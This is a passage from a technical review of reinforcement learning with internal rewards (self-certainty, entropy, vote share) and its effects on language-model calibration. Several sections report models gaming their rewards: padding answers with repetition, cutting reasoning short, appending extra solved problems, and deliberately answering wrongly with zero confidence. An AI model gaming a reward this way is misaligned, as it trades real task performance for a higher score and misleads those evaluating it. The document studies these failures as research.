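The method is called Intuitor. Zhao and colleagues trained their default model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the 7,500 problems of MATH for 58 updates of 128 problems each, or about one pass through the data. They trained a second copy with GRPO on the true answers under the same settings. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty and to 63.6% with true answers.

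They then compared the self-certainty of correct and incorrect MATH500 answers with a Mann–Whitney U test. The Intuitor model had the lowest p-value and the largest effect size. Its self-certainty was higher overall but still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well.

This test is closely related to AUROC. Its statistic $U$ counts the correct–incorrect pairs that are in the right order, so

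$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{U}{n_{\text{correct}}\,n_{\text{incorrect}}}.$$

The effect size rises with AUROC. It can also depend on the proportion of correct answers, but the two models had similar accuracy, so the larger effect size means a better ranking. The p-value is less informative, because it only tests whether the ranking beats chance. With 306 correct answers and 194 incorrect ones, an AUROC of 0.6 would give a p-value below 0.001. Comparing two p-values also doesn't test whether one model ranks its answers better than the other.

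### What the comparison leaves open

Zhao and colleagues generated their test answers by always taking the most probable next token. This gives one answer per question, so the test compares answers to different questions, and a model can do well by being more certain on easy problems. That is useful to the maths tutor deciding which questions to hand to a teacher. But Intuitor's reward compares several solutions to the same problem, and the test doesn't show whether self-certainty still picks out the correct ones.

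The comparison is also between two trained models. The figure's caption names only these two, and the text mentions higher confidence than "baseline models" but doesn't report how well self-certainty ranked the untrained model's answers. If training on true answers damaged the ranking, Intuitor could have come out ahead just by damaging it less. The result shows that the ranking survived training with Intuitor, but not that it improved.

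Finally, the run was short, and its last updates were small because the learning rate followed a cosine schedule. The model was still far from giving a single answer to every question. Zhao and colleagues tracked how much correctness varied among the solutions to each problem, and this variation fell by about as much under Intuitor as under training on true answers.

### How the ranking can improve while the level rises

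Training on vote share eventually produces ties because vote share cannot exceed one, whereas self-certainty has no upper limit and can keep rising on every question without producing ties. GRPO compares each solution only with others to the same problem, so the reward does not directly push easy and hard problems towards the same self-certainty.

An invented example with six questions shows the ranking improving as the level rises:

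| | Self-certainty of correct answers | Self-certainty of incorrect answers | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20, 22, 24 | 19, 21, 23 | 21.5 | 0.67 |
| After training | 30, 32, 34 | 27, 28, 31 | 30.3 | 0.89 |

Every value rose, by 10 for the correct answers and by 7 or 8 for the incorrect ones. A tutor that handed over every question with a value below 20 would have caught one error before training and none afterwards, even though the ranking improved. It would need a new threshold, and choosing one requires some marked answers.

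Confidence might rise more for correct answers because training first teaches the model to set out its solutions clearly. That may remove most of the uncertainty when the model can solve the problem, but when it can't, the steps themselves stay uncertain. This explanation is a guess, and the reward doesn't guarantee that correct answers will gain more.

### Probability rewards short answers

He et al. compared five internal rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with settings tuned separately for each reward. Self-certainty and the majority vote degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. The other three rewards failed in ways that follow from their formulas.

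One of them was the probability of the whole solution, the product of its token probabilities:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Each token's probability is at most one, so extra tokens can only lower the product. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 50-token solution scores 0.61 and a 500-token solution scores 0.007. The model can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning than by reasoning well, and in He and colleagues' run its answers became very short. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the logarithm of this product as the reward, both length and accuracy dropped sharply. After such training, a high value mostly indicates that the answer is short.

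He et al. suggest that the average log-probability would probably reduce this bias. But that reward, another of the five, stopped the answers from being too short and made them too long instead.

### Entropy rewards repetition

Average log-probability and average token entropy both divide by length, so a model can improve its score by adding predictable text. Repetition is very predictable, because once a phrase has appeared several times, the next copy is easy to guess. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30. Adding 600 tokens of repetition with an average entropy of 0.01 brings the overall average down to

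$$\frac{200\times0.30+600\times0.01}{800}=0.083.$$

The entropy falls by almost three quarters, although the reasoning is the same. In He and colleagues' experiment, both rewards led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. Low entropy then indicates how much of the text is predictable from the text just before it. The vote-trained model did the reverse, writing random words before the answer 1.

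Zhao and colleagues saw a more extreme case with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which often repeated itself even before training. After a few updates on the entropy reward, it wrote the same character whatever the question. Rewarding average log-probability made the same model's answers longer and its training unstable. The researchers also trained the stronger Qwen2.5-3B for two passes through MATH. Its accuracy peaked at a similar level with entropy and self-certainty, then held steady with self-certainty but declined with entropy.

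Self-certainty is also averaged over tokens, so padding can raise it too. It may be less exposed than entropy because it can be higher for a choice between two sensible words than for a single near-certain one, as in the four-token example near the start, whereas entropy penalises such a choice. This protection is only partial. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to score self-certainty, the model being trained learned to add an extra solved problem to its answers.

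### Other conditions for stable training

How a signal is used in training also matters. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters directly to raise self-certainty, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. A direct adjustment can make every next-token prediction more peaked, whether or not the solution is good. GRPO raises self-certainty less directly, by favouring sampled solutions with higher self-certainty than others to the same problem.

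Even with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed severely at the start of training when Zhao and colleagues used the settings for the 3B model. Even before training, the 7B model tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and training strengthened this tendency. They stabilised training by simplifying the prompt, cutting the learning rate to a third and sampling more solutions per problem.

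They also gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards, which severely damaged its performance. Intuitor's gains are therefore unlikely to have come from GRPO alone.

### Early gains and later decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on MATH with self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability. As in Intuitor, each update used 128 problems. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on MATH500 was:

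| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

The run in the first row used Intuitor's model and training data, yet after 60 updates the model was worse than when it started. Zhao and colleagues reported 61.2% after 58 updates. Their prompt for this model ended with an instruction to stop immediately after the final answer, and the prompt in *No Free Lunch* did not. Zhao and colleagues expected the prompt to strongly influence Intuitor's training, though they did not test it separately, so this difference could partly explain the worse result. The training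 software also differed, and perhaps the drift penalty did too, since Zhao and colleagues give its strength as 0.005 in one place and 0.0005 in another.

The early gain for Qwen2.5-3B came from the format of its answers. Zhang and colleagues sorted about 500 MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the requested format:

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
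|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Measured accuracy rose by six points over the first 20 updates, while the number of right answers stayed almost the same. (The paper gives the total for the last row as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers. The two totals seem to have been swapped.) Rising self-certainty during this period would have accompanied better formatting but no improvement in the mathematics.

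This helps explain why the models differ. Base models start with higher entropy and have more to learn about following instructions. Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model in different proportions and trained the mixtures on self-certainty. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved considerably, while one at 0.44 hardly improved. Only the maths-trained model avoided the later decline and kept improving for all 80 updates.

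Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. They counted words such as "wait", "but" and "check", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. In one problem, the correct remainder of a long polynomial is $-13x+3$. The model got this right after 40 updates on token entropy. After 80, it found all the right terms but added them incorrectly and answered $-5x+3$ without checking.

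The word counts fit this explanation only loosely. In Qwen2.5-3B, the words became over 40% less frequent during the first 20 updates, while measured accuracy was rising. In Qwen3-4B, their frequency had stopped declining by update 20, but accuracy fell another five points over the next 20.

These runs also show that self-certainty is not always the safer reward. On Qwen2.5-3B, both other rewards made training collapse by update 40. But after 80 updates on token entropy, Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.2% and Qwen3-4B scored 78.8%, far above their scores with self-certainty. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-1.7B had often found the right answer before training but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. A reward that discourages this rechecking can help such a model for quite a while.

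### Self-certainty late in training

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, ran Intuitor again on three models. Each run was one pass through MATH, but with only 64 problems per update, so it took 115 updates. For Qwen3-1.7B, they recorded:

| Updates | Average self-certainty | Entropy | Accuracy on MATH test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55.0 | 0.096 | 73.4% |
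| 80 | 61.5 | 0.028 | 0% |

Accuracy also fell to zero in the run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0. The collapse was only partial in another comparison in the same paper, where Intuitor's accuracy peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%.

In one MATH500 problem, the solver must add up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284), then add up the proper divisors of that sum. At its best checkpoint, the Intuitor model gave the correct answer, 284, with a self-certainty of 93.7. At the final checkpoint, it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It then checked the incomplete list several times and reached a wrong answer. Its self-certainty was 101.6, and the response was about a third longer. Text that repeats earlier steps is predictable even when those steps contain an error.

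Averaging over all tokens may hide which ones the model is still uncertain about. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the most certain tenth of the tokens in each solution, accuracy rose quickly and then fell steeply. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement, and accuracy ended at about 60%.

These measurements show that the level had become badly misleading, but they don't measure the ranking. There is an indirect reason to think that the ranking within questions also suffers. Suppose training changes the odds between solutions in proportion to $e^{\theta r}$, where $r$ is each solution's reward and $\theta$ grows as training continues. If the rewards stay fixed, accuracy $a$ on a question changes at the rate

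$$\frac{da}{d\theta}=a(1-a)\left(\bar r_{\text{correct}}-\bar r_{\text{incorrect}}\right).$$

Accuracy rises only while correct solutions have a higher average reward than incorrect ones. A long decline in accuracy therefore suggests that self-certainty has started to give incorrect solutions higher rewards on many questions. It does not prove this, because in real training most of the change on one question comes from updates on other questions.

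Lu and colleagues construct a small example of this. A model can give three kinds of answer to one question: a common wrong answer with low self-certainty, the correct answer with medium self-certainty, and a rare wrong answer with high self-certainty. The AUROC here is the chance that the correct answer has higher self-certainty than a randomly sampled wrong one.

| Stage | Common wrong answer | Correct answer | Rare wrong answer | AUROC |
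|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.99 |
| Peak accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% | 0.50 |
| Later | 2% | 25% | 73% | 0.03 |

At first, rewarding high self-certainty mostly moves probability from the common wrong answer to the correct one. Once that wrong answer is rare, the same reward moves probability from the correct answer to the wrong answer with higher self-certainty. Ranking answers by self-certainty is already useless when accuracy peaks, and average self-certainty keeps rising as accuracy falls.

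The example is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' result, because they compared answers to different questions after a short run that had raised accuracy. A model could still be more certain on easy problems than on hard ones even when self-certainty no longer identified the best solution to each problem. Testing this would require several graded solutions per question from checkpoints before and after the peak.

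## Rewarding correct answers also changes confidence

Reinforcement learning sharpens a model even when it rewards correct answers. So when confidence becomes less informative after training on votes or self-certainty, some of that loss might not come from rewarding confidence. Training on correct answers is a useful control, because the algorithm can stay the same while the reward no longer depends on the model's own confidence.

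### What a true-answer reward should do

If the model sometimes gets a question right, rewarding correct answers makes the right answer more common, even if a wrong answer was the most common at first. But GRPO makes no update when every sampled solution is wrong, so the reward can't directly lower the model's confidence in a mistake it always makes.

In the earlier illustration with 100 questions, the majority answer was right on 78, and the model never produced the correct answer to the other 22. Training to the limit with each reward gives:

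| | Before | Trained on the vote | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer accuracy | 64.2% | 78% | 78% |
| Average vote share | 78% | 100% | 91.8% |
| ECE, against majority accuracy | 0 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both rewards leave the average vote share too high, but they have opposite effects on the ranking. Rewarding true answers raises the share to one on the 78 questions the model can solve and leaves it at its starting value of 0.9 or 0.5 on the 22 it can't. The maths tutor could then catch every error by handing over all questions with a vote share below one.

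This holds only for the training questions. On new questions, the model may have learned to reason better, to be more certain in general, or both. A general rise in certainty would make the level worse and could improve or worsen the ranking.

### Confidence before and after GRPO

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a set of maths problems with true answers, for about 120 updates and with no penalty for drift. They measured the probability of the model's tokens and, with a different prompt, its stated confidence. Averaging their results over MATH500, two years of AIME and two years of AMC gives:

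| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.776 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

(The paper prints 0.248 for the second ECE and 0.796 for the first AUROC, but neither matches its own results for the five benchmarks.)

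After this kind of training, ECE fell for both signals on all five benchmarks, and in nine of ten further comparisons with Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ma and colleagues conclude that the training severely damages calibration, but they base this on a different measure, which adds up the calibration gaps only for groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probability, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By definition, it can't be larger than ECE, because it leaves out some of the gaps that ECE includes, but after training it was larger. Ma and colleagues must have calculated at least one of the two measures differently from the formulas they give, so it is hard to know what the rise means.

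They also report that average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Accuracy rose by 15 points, compared with about ten for confidence, so the average gap between them should have narrowed. The variance of the confidence values fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which would make a confidence threshold set before training unreliable.

The evidence that training damaged the ranking is stronger. The AUROC of stated confidence fell on every maths benchmark and ended close to chance. GRPO had not rewarded stated confidence, so this was a side effect of rewarding the answers. The AUROC of token probability fell much less. Training doesn't always reduce AUROC. When Ma and colleagues trained on programming problems instead, it rose on all three coding benchmarks, from 0.634 to 0.693 on one of them.

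*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a more extreme result for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on true answers to factual questions with some of the supporting text removed. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The ECE of stated confidence improved from 0.53 to 0.37, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so stated confidence had become useless for finding errors. A model with 63% accuracy that stated full confidence in every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC.

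### Does rewarding whole solutions cause overconfidence?

Ma and colleagues blame overconfidence on giving one reward to a whole solution. They argue that the model earns the highest reward by putting all its probability on a single correct solution. But a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions earns just as much, as they acknowledge in the full proof in their appendix, and being certain of a correct answer isn't overconfidence.

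A model's probabilities change smoothly as a question changes, whereas the correct answer can change abruptly. Near-certainty learned on one question can therefore carry over to a similar question where the same answer is wrong. The argument needs this step, although it is explained only briefly. It is plausible, and it predicts that the level of confidence will become less reliable mainly on questions unlike those in training.

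In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on correct answers to 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets. Their signal was agreement in meaning among 16 sampled answers, which equals 1 if all the answers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings.

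On HotpotQA, ECE fell for all three models, though only slightly for two of them. On the other three datasets it rose in seven of nine cases. Most of these rises were under 0.02, but for Llama on one dataset ECE went from 0.119 to 0.169. This fits the idea that gains in confidence carry over to other datasets more than gains in accuracy do. Confidence still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well as before. Each model's average AUROC across the four datasets changed by no more than 0.02, and Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.705 to 0.809.

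Yu and colleagues point out that a true-answer reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree. The model can therefore settle on one wrong answer without any added penalty. With the majority-vote reward, the model earns reward for doing so.

### The conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues also derive a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. For one question, let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ its average confidence. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the model's confidence in that solution. They assume that the model is overconfident ($c>a$) and that correct solutions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

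Raising accuracy moves probability towards the correct solutions, which also raises $c$. Reducing the calibration error of an overconfident model seems to require lowering $c$. For a calibration loss $\ell$, they find that the inner product of the two gradients is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

This is negative, so the two goals pull in opposite directions.

The derivation leaves out the fact that accuracy is rising too. Calibration error depends on the gap between $c$ and $a$, and the same step changes both. If the loss is the squared gap, $(c-a)^2$, the complete inner product is

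$$2(c-a)\,a(1-a)\,\big[1-(\bar\phi_{\text{correct}}-\bar\phi_{\text{incorrect}})\big].$$

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the term in square brackets can't be negative and the conflict disappears. For example, suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.9 in correct solutions and 0.8 in wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.84, which is 44 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60%, average confidence rises only to 0.86, and the gap shrinks to 26 points.

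The original result applies to a calibration reward that treats accuracy as a fixed target. Such a reward favours less confident solutions, which are more often wrong, so the result may help explain why adding a calibration term can reduce accuracy. But it doesn't explain why rewarding correct answers alone would cause overconfidence. The derivation holds the model's confidence in each solution fixed, and that confidence would have to rise for the gap between confidence and accuracy to widen.

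### Supervised, reinforcement and preference training

Other ways of learning from true answers can affect confidence differently. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three of them on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with training data from the same seven tasks:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the text of correct answers, as pretraining does with ordinary text.
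- GRPO scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
- Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

For multiple-choice questions, their signal was the probability of the chosen option. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together. The averages over the seven tasks were:

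| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both reduced ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the gain in accuracy. DPO made the ranking worse, while GRPO left it about the same. Their abstract's claim that both methods made confidence less reliable is therefore true only of DPO's ranking. The model's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning, so the first row doesn't show the model's confidence before any such training.

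The clearest result is the advantage of supervised training, and a simple calculation explains it. Suppose the model is judging a group of answers that it can't tell apart, 60% of which are right. Let $P$ be its probability of saying "yes". Supervised training maximises

$$0.6\log P+0.4\log(1-P),$$

which is highest at $P=0.6$, the true rate. A reward of 1 for each correct judgement has an expected value of

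$$0.6P+0.4(1-P),$$

which keeps rising until $P=1$. The reward therefore favours a definite "yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and a definite "no" otherwise. DPO has a less extreme optimum in theory, but at the setting Xie and colleagues used, it would multiply the starting odds of "yes" by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300.

Their results on trivia questions match this closely. They sorted the answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size. The middle four were:

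| Group | Supervised: accuracy | Supervised: confidence | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.3% | 0.312 | 30.2% | 0.000 |
| 5 | 44.0% | 0.457 | 44.4% | 0.011 |
| 6 | 63.8% | 0.644 | 66.6% | 0.959 |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0.784 | 79.5% | 1.000 |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost zero to almost one as accuracy passes 50%. Before training, it jumped too early, reaching 0.977 in a group that was only 34% accurate, so GRPO improved both ECE and AUROC on this task.

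All three methods in this experiment also trained the model to judge its own answers, using the true results. This supervised training in effect calibrated the signal directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues offer evidence without that complication. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B, using vote share as the measure of confidence: one with pretraining only, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO added. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. Their theory explains why pretraining and supervised training can produce calibration, but it doesn't imply that other methods must destroy it.

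### Overconfidence about random outcomes

One part of GRPO can cause overconfidence even when the reward is designed to prevent it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a partly random yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

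The first experiment used artificial data with 20 categories of question, each with its own rate of "yes". GRPO drove the model to state the lowest allowed probability, 0.01, for every category with a rate below one half, and the highest, 0.99, for every category above it. ECE was 0.239 and AUROC 0.75. Removing the step that divides rewards by the group's standard deviation cut ECE to 0.002 and raised AUROC to 0.82, without changing accuracy. With Qwen3-4B and data from real gene-editing experiments, the same change cut ECE from 0.292 to 0.036. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that do not divide by this standard deviation, were also well calibrated.

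To see why the division matters, suppose the true probability is 0.8 and half of the samples in each group say 0.8 while the other half say 0.9. When the outcome is "yes", 0.9 earns 0.12 more than 0.8. When it is "no", 0.9 earns 0.69 less. The second case is rarer but costs enough to make 0.8 the better answer on average:

$$0.8\times0.12-0.2\times0.69=-0.04.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into the same advantages, +1 for the better prediction and −1 for the worse. The prediction of 0.9 then has an average advantage of $0.8-0.2=+0.6$, so GRPO moves the model towards it. The division removes the extra penalty for being confidently wrong.

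Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain the other results in the same way, because the rewards there were 0 or 1. With such a reward, the expected standard deviation in a yes-or-no judgement is the same whichever answer turns out to be right, so the division doesn't favour either answer. The reward itself favours certainty, and removing the division would not fix that.

### Both rewards on the same model

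Two studies compare self-certainty in models trained on true answers and models trained to maximise self-certainty, and their results disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong MATH500 answers better in the model trained to maximise it than in the model trained on true answers. They also found that training on true answers raised average self-certainty, so a rise in confidence doesn't by itself show that a model was trained with an internal reward.

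*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite for programming. After 105 updates of training on either true rewards or self-certainty, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They measured how well certainty separated correct from incorrect solutions, using twice the AUROC minus one. Training on true rewards gave better separation on every measure of certainty they tried. As expected from an internal reward, training on self-certainty had raised certainty for correct and incorrect solutions alike, which narrowed the difference between them.

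The studies differ in subject, length of training and how they sampled answers. Zhao and colleagues compared answers to different questions, and this choice can affect the result considerably. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from a model's internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower among answers to the same question than over all answers together. The programming test used eight solutions per problem, so it is at least partly a comparison within problems, which is closer to what the self-certainty reward acts on. The test's result also agrees better with the later runs of Intuitor, in which self-certainty kept rising as accuracy fell.

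## Training stated confidence to match the vote share

Every internal reward described so far is highest when the model is as confident, or as consistent, as it can be. A reward for accurate confidence is instead highest when the model has high confidence in answers that are usually right and low confidence in answers that are usually wrong, so maximising it needn't make the signal uninformative. However, it is hard to score the accuracy of confidence without an answer key.

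### Why the squared gap works

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome $Z$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is judging a group of answers that it can't tell apart, and a fraction $p$ of them are right. The average score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Lower is better, and the last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the best confidence to state is $p$. If 60% of the answers are right, the average squared gap is 0.24 when the model states 0.6 and 0.40 when it states 1. Without the squaring, the average gap in this example would be smallest at $c=1$, so it would favour certainty, like the reward for correct yes-or-no judgements in the previous section.

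Even perfectly accurate confidence may not show which answer is right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes two guesses, one of them right, and states a confidence of 1/2 for both.

### Accurate confidence with true answers

Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a reward for correctness:

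$$Z-(c-Z)^2.$$

In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model that states its true chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that the Brier term is safe only if its weight is no greater than that of the correctness term. At twice the weight, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p^2-p$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, while a deliberate mistake with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. They found that models can learn to make such deliberate mistakes on ordinary datasets.

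Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which lacked some or all of the text needed to answer them. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
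| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

As the previous section noted, rewarding correctness alone left stated confidence useless for finding errors. RLCR made it informative but lowered accuracy by one point. The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, ECE fell only to 0.34, whereas RLCR without that analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

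The calibration carried over only partly to the other datasets, where the ECE was still large at 0.21. RLCR also needs the true answers to all its training questions.

### Votes in place of true answers

Test-time calibration learning, or TTCL, dates from October 2026 and keeps both rewards without using any true answers. Zhang and colleagues have the model write 32 responses to each test question, each containing some reasoning, a final answer and a stated confidence. They score each response against a record of earlier votes on the same question:

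- The answer scores 1 if it matches the most common answer in the record, and 0 otherwise.
- The stated confidence $c$ scores $-(c-s)^2$, where $s$ is the share of recorded votes for the answer that the response gives.

For the majority answer, $s$ is the vote share. In the earlier example, five of eight solutions end in 15, two in the correct answer, 12, and one in 9. If the record holds those votes, only 15 earns the correctness reward. The confidence targets are 0.625 for 15, 0.25 for 12 and 0.125 for 9. The model learns to answer 15 more often, but to state only 0.625 when it does. (On this question, the targets rank a wrong answer above the right one.)

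The correctness reward changes only the reasoning and the answer, and the confidence reward changes only the tokens that state the confidence. The model therefore gains nothing from choosing a worse answer to make its confidence look accurate. RLCR and TTCL also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can push stated probabilities to extremes.

### The feedback loop and the record

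If the confidence target came from the model's current votes instead of a record, the target for 15 would rise as the correctness reward made that answer more common. The stated confidence would rise with it towards 100%. The model would end up stating full confidence in a wrong answer and earning the maximum of both rewards.

The record slows this loop. It starts with the untrained model's votes and stays fixed during each pass through the questions. At the end of the pass, it takes in 1% of the new votes:

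$$q_{e+1}=0.99\,q_e+0.01\,\hat q_e,$$

where $q_e$ is the recorded distribution of answers during pass $e$ and $\hat q_e$ is the distribution the model produced in that pass. After $n$ passes, the original votes still have a weight of $0.99^n$. That is 90% after the ten passes used for MATH500 and the factual questions, and 67% after the 40 used for AMC and AIME. Even if every new response ended in 15, its target would rise from 0.625 to only 0.66 in ten passes or 0.75 in 40. After 300 passes it would reach 0.98, so the protection depends on stopping fairly early.

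In the illustration with 100 questions, complete sharpening makes the current vote share useless for finding errors. If the model had learned to state the original shares, its stated confidence would still have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.74, and the maths tutor could still use it to choose which questions to hand over.

There is less evidence about what happens without the record. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 using its current votes as targets. They show four problems on which its answers converged on a mistake while its stated confidence rose towards 1, but they give no ECE or AUROC for the whole run. These examples show that the loop occurs, but not how often or how much the record improves the overall results.

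### Results on the test questions

Zhang and colleagues applied TTCL to three models on eight benchmarks, training on each benchmark separately and testing on the same questions. ECE fell in all 24 cases. AUROC rose in every case where the model got anything right. A selection:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 20.4% → 28.3% | 0.739 → 0.065 | 0.652 → 0.856 |
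| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 80.6% → 86.6% | 0.155 → 0.029 | 0.670 → 0.866 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 84.4% → 89.0% | 0.183 → 0.131 | 0.717 → 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 2.2% → 3.5% | 0.906 → 0.352 | 0.564 → 0.623 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 36.9% → 50.2% | 0.451 → 0.335 | 0.522 → 0.639 |

TTCL also improved calibration where training on labels from another subject had not. After RLCR training on maths, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.730 on NQ, a set of factual questions from real users. TTCL on those questions reduced the ECE to 0.290.

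A variant of TTCL shows why the confidence target has to be a share. It treats the majority answer as simply correct, so the target is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. With Qwen3-4B, this made the ranking worse than before training on all four benchmarks tested:

| Questions | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, majority treated as correct | AUROC, TTCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.703 | 0.698 | 0.910 |
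| AIME 2024 | 0.652 | 0.574 | 0.856 |
| NQ | 0.705 | 0.688 | 0.848 |
| HotpotQA | 0.703 | 0.554 | 0.744 or 0.816 |

The two figures for TTCL on HotpotQA come from different tables in the paper, which also give different values for its ECE (0.244 and 0.367). The variant did much worse, with an ECE of 0.853. With Qwen3-8B, its AUROC rose on the two maths datasets but fell on the two factual ones.

By the Brier argument, the variant fails because it teaches the model to state the probability that its answer is the majority answer, and training on the vote drives that probability to one. Confidence targets are low only for minority answers, and training makes those answers rare.

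*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar problem with a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The confidence targets were based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, so the method used labels. The first training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, and nearly all its targets were high. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Adding questions whose most common answer was wrong, which had low targets, raised AUROC to 0.774. Cacioli tried this second set only after the planned experiment had failed, so the result needs repeating.

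### How much the untrained votes already contained

Because the update is so slow, TTCL mostly teaches the model to state how its untrained version voted. Those votes, which TTCL collects before training starts, are the natural baseline. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the votes predict accuracy, so there is no direct measurement of what the training adds.

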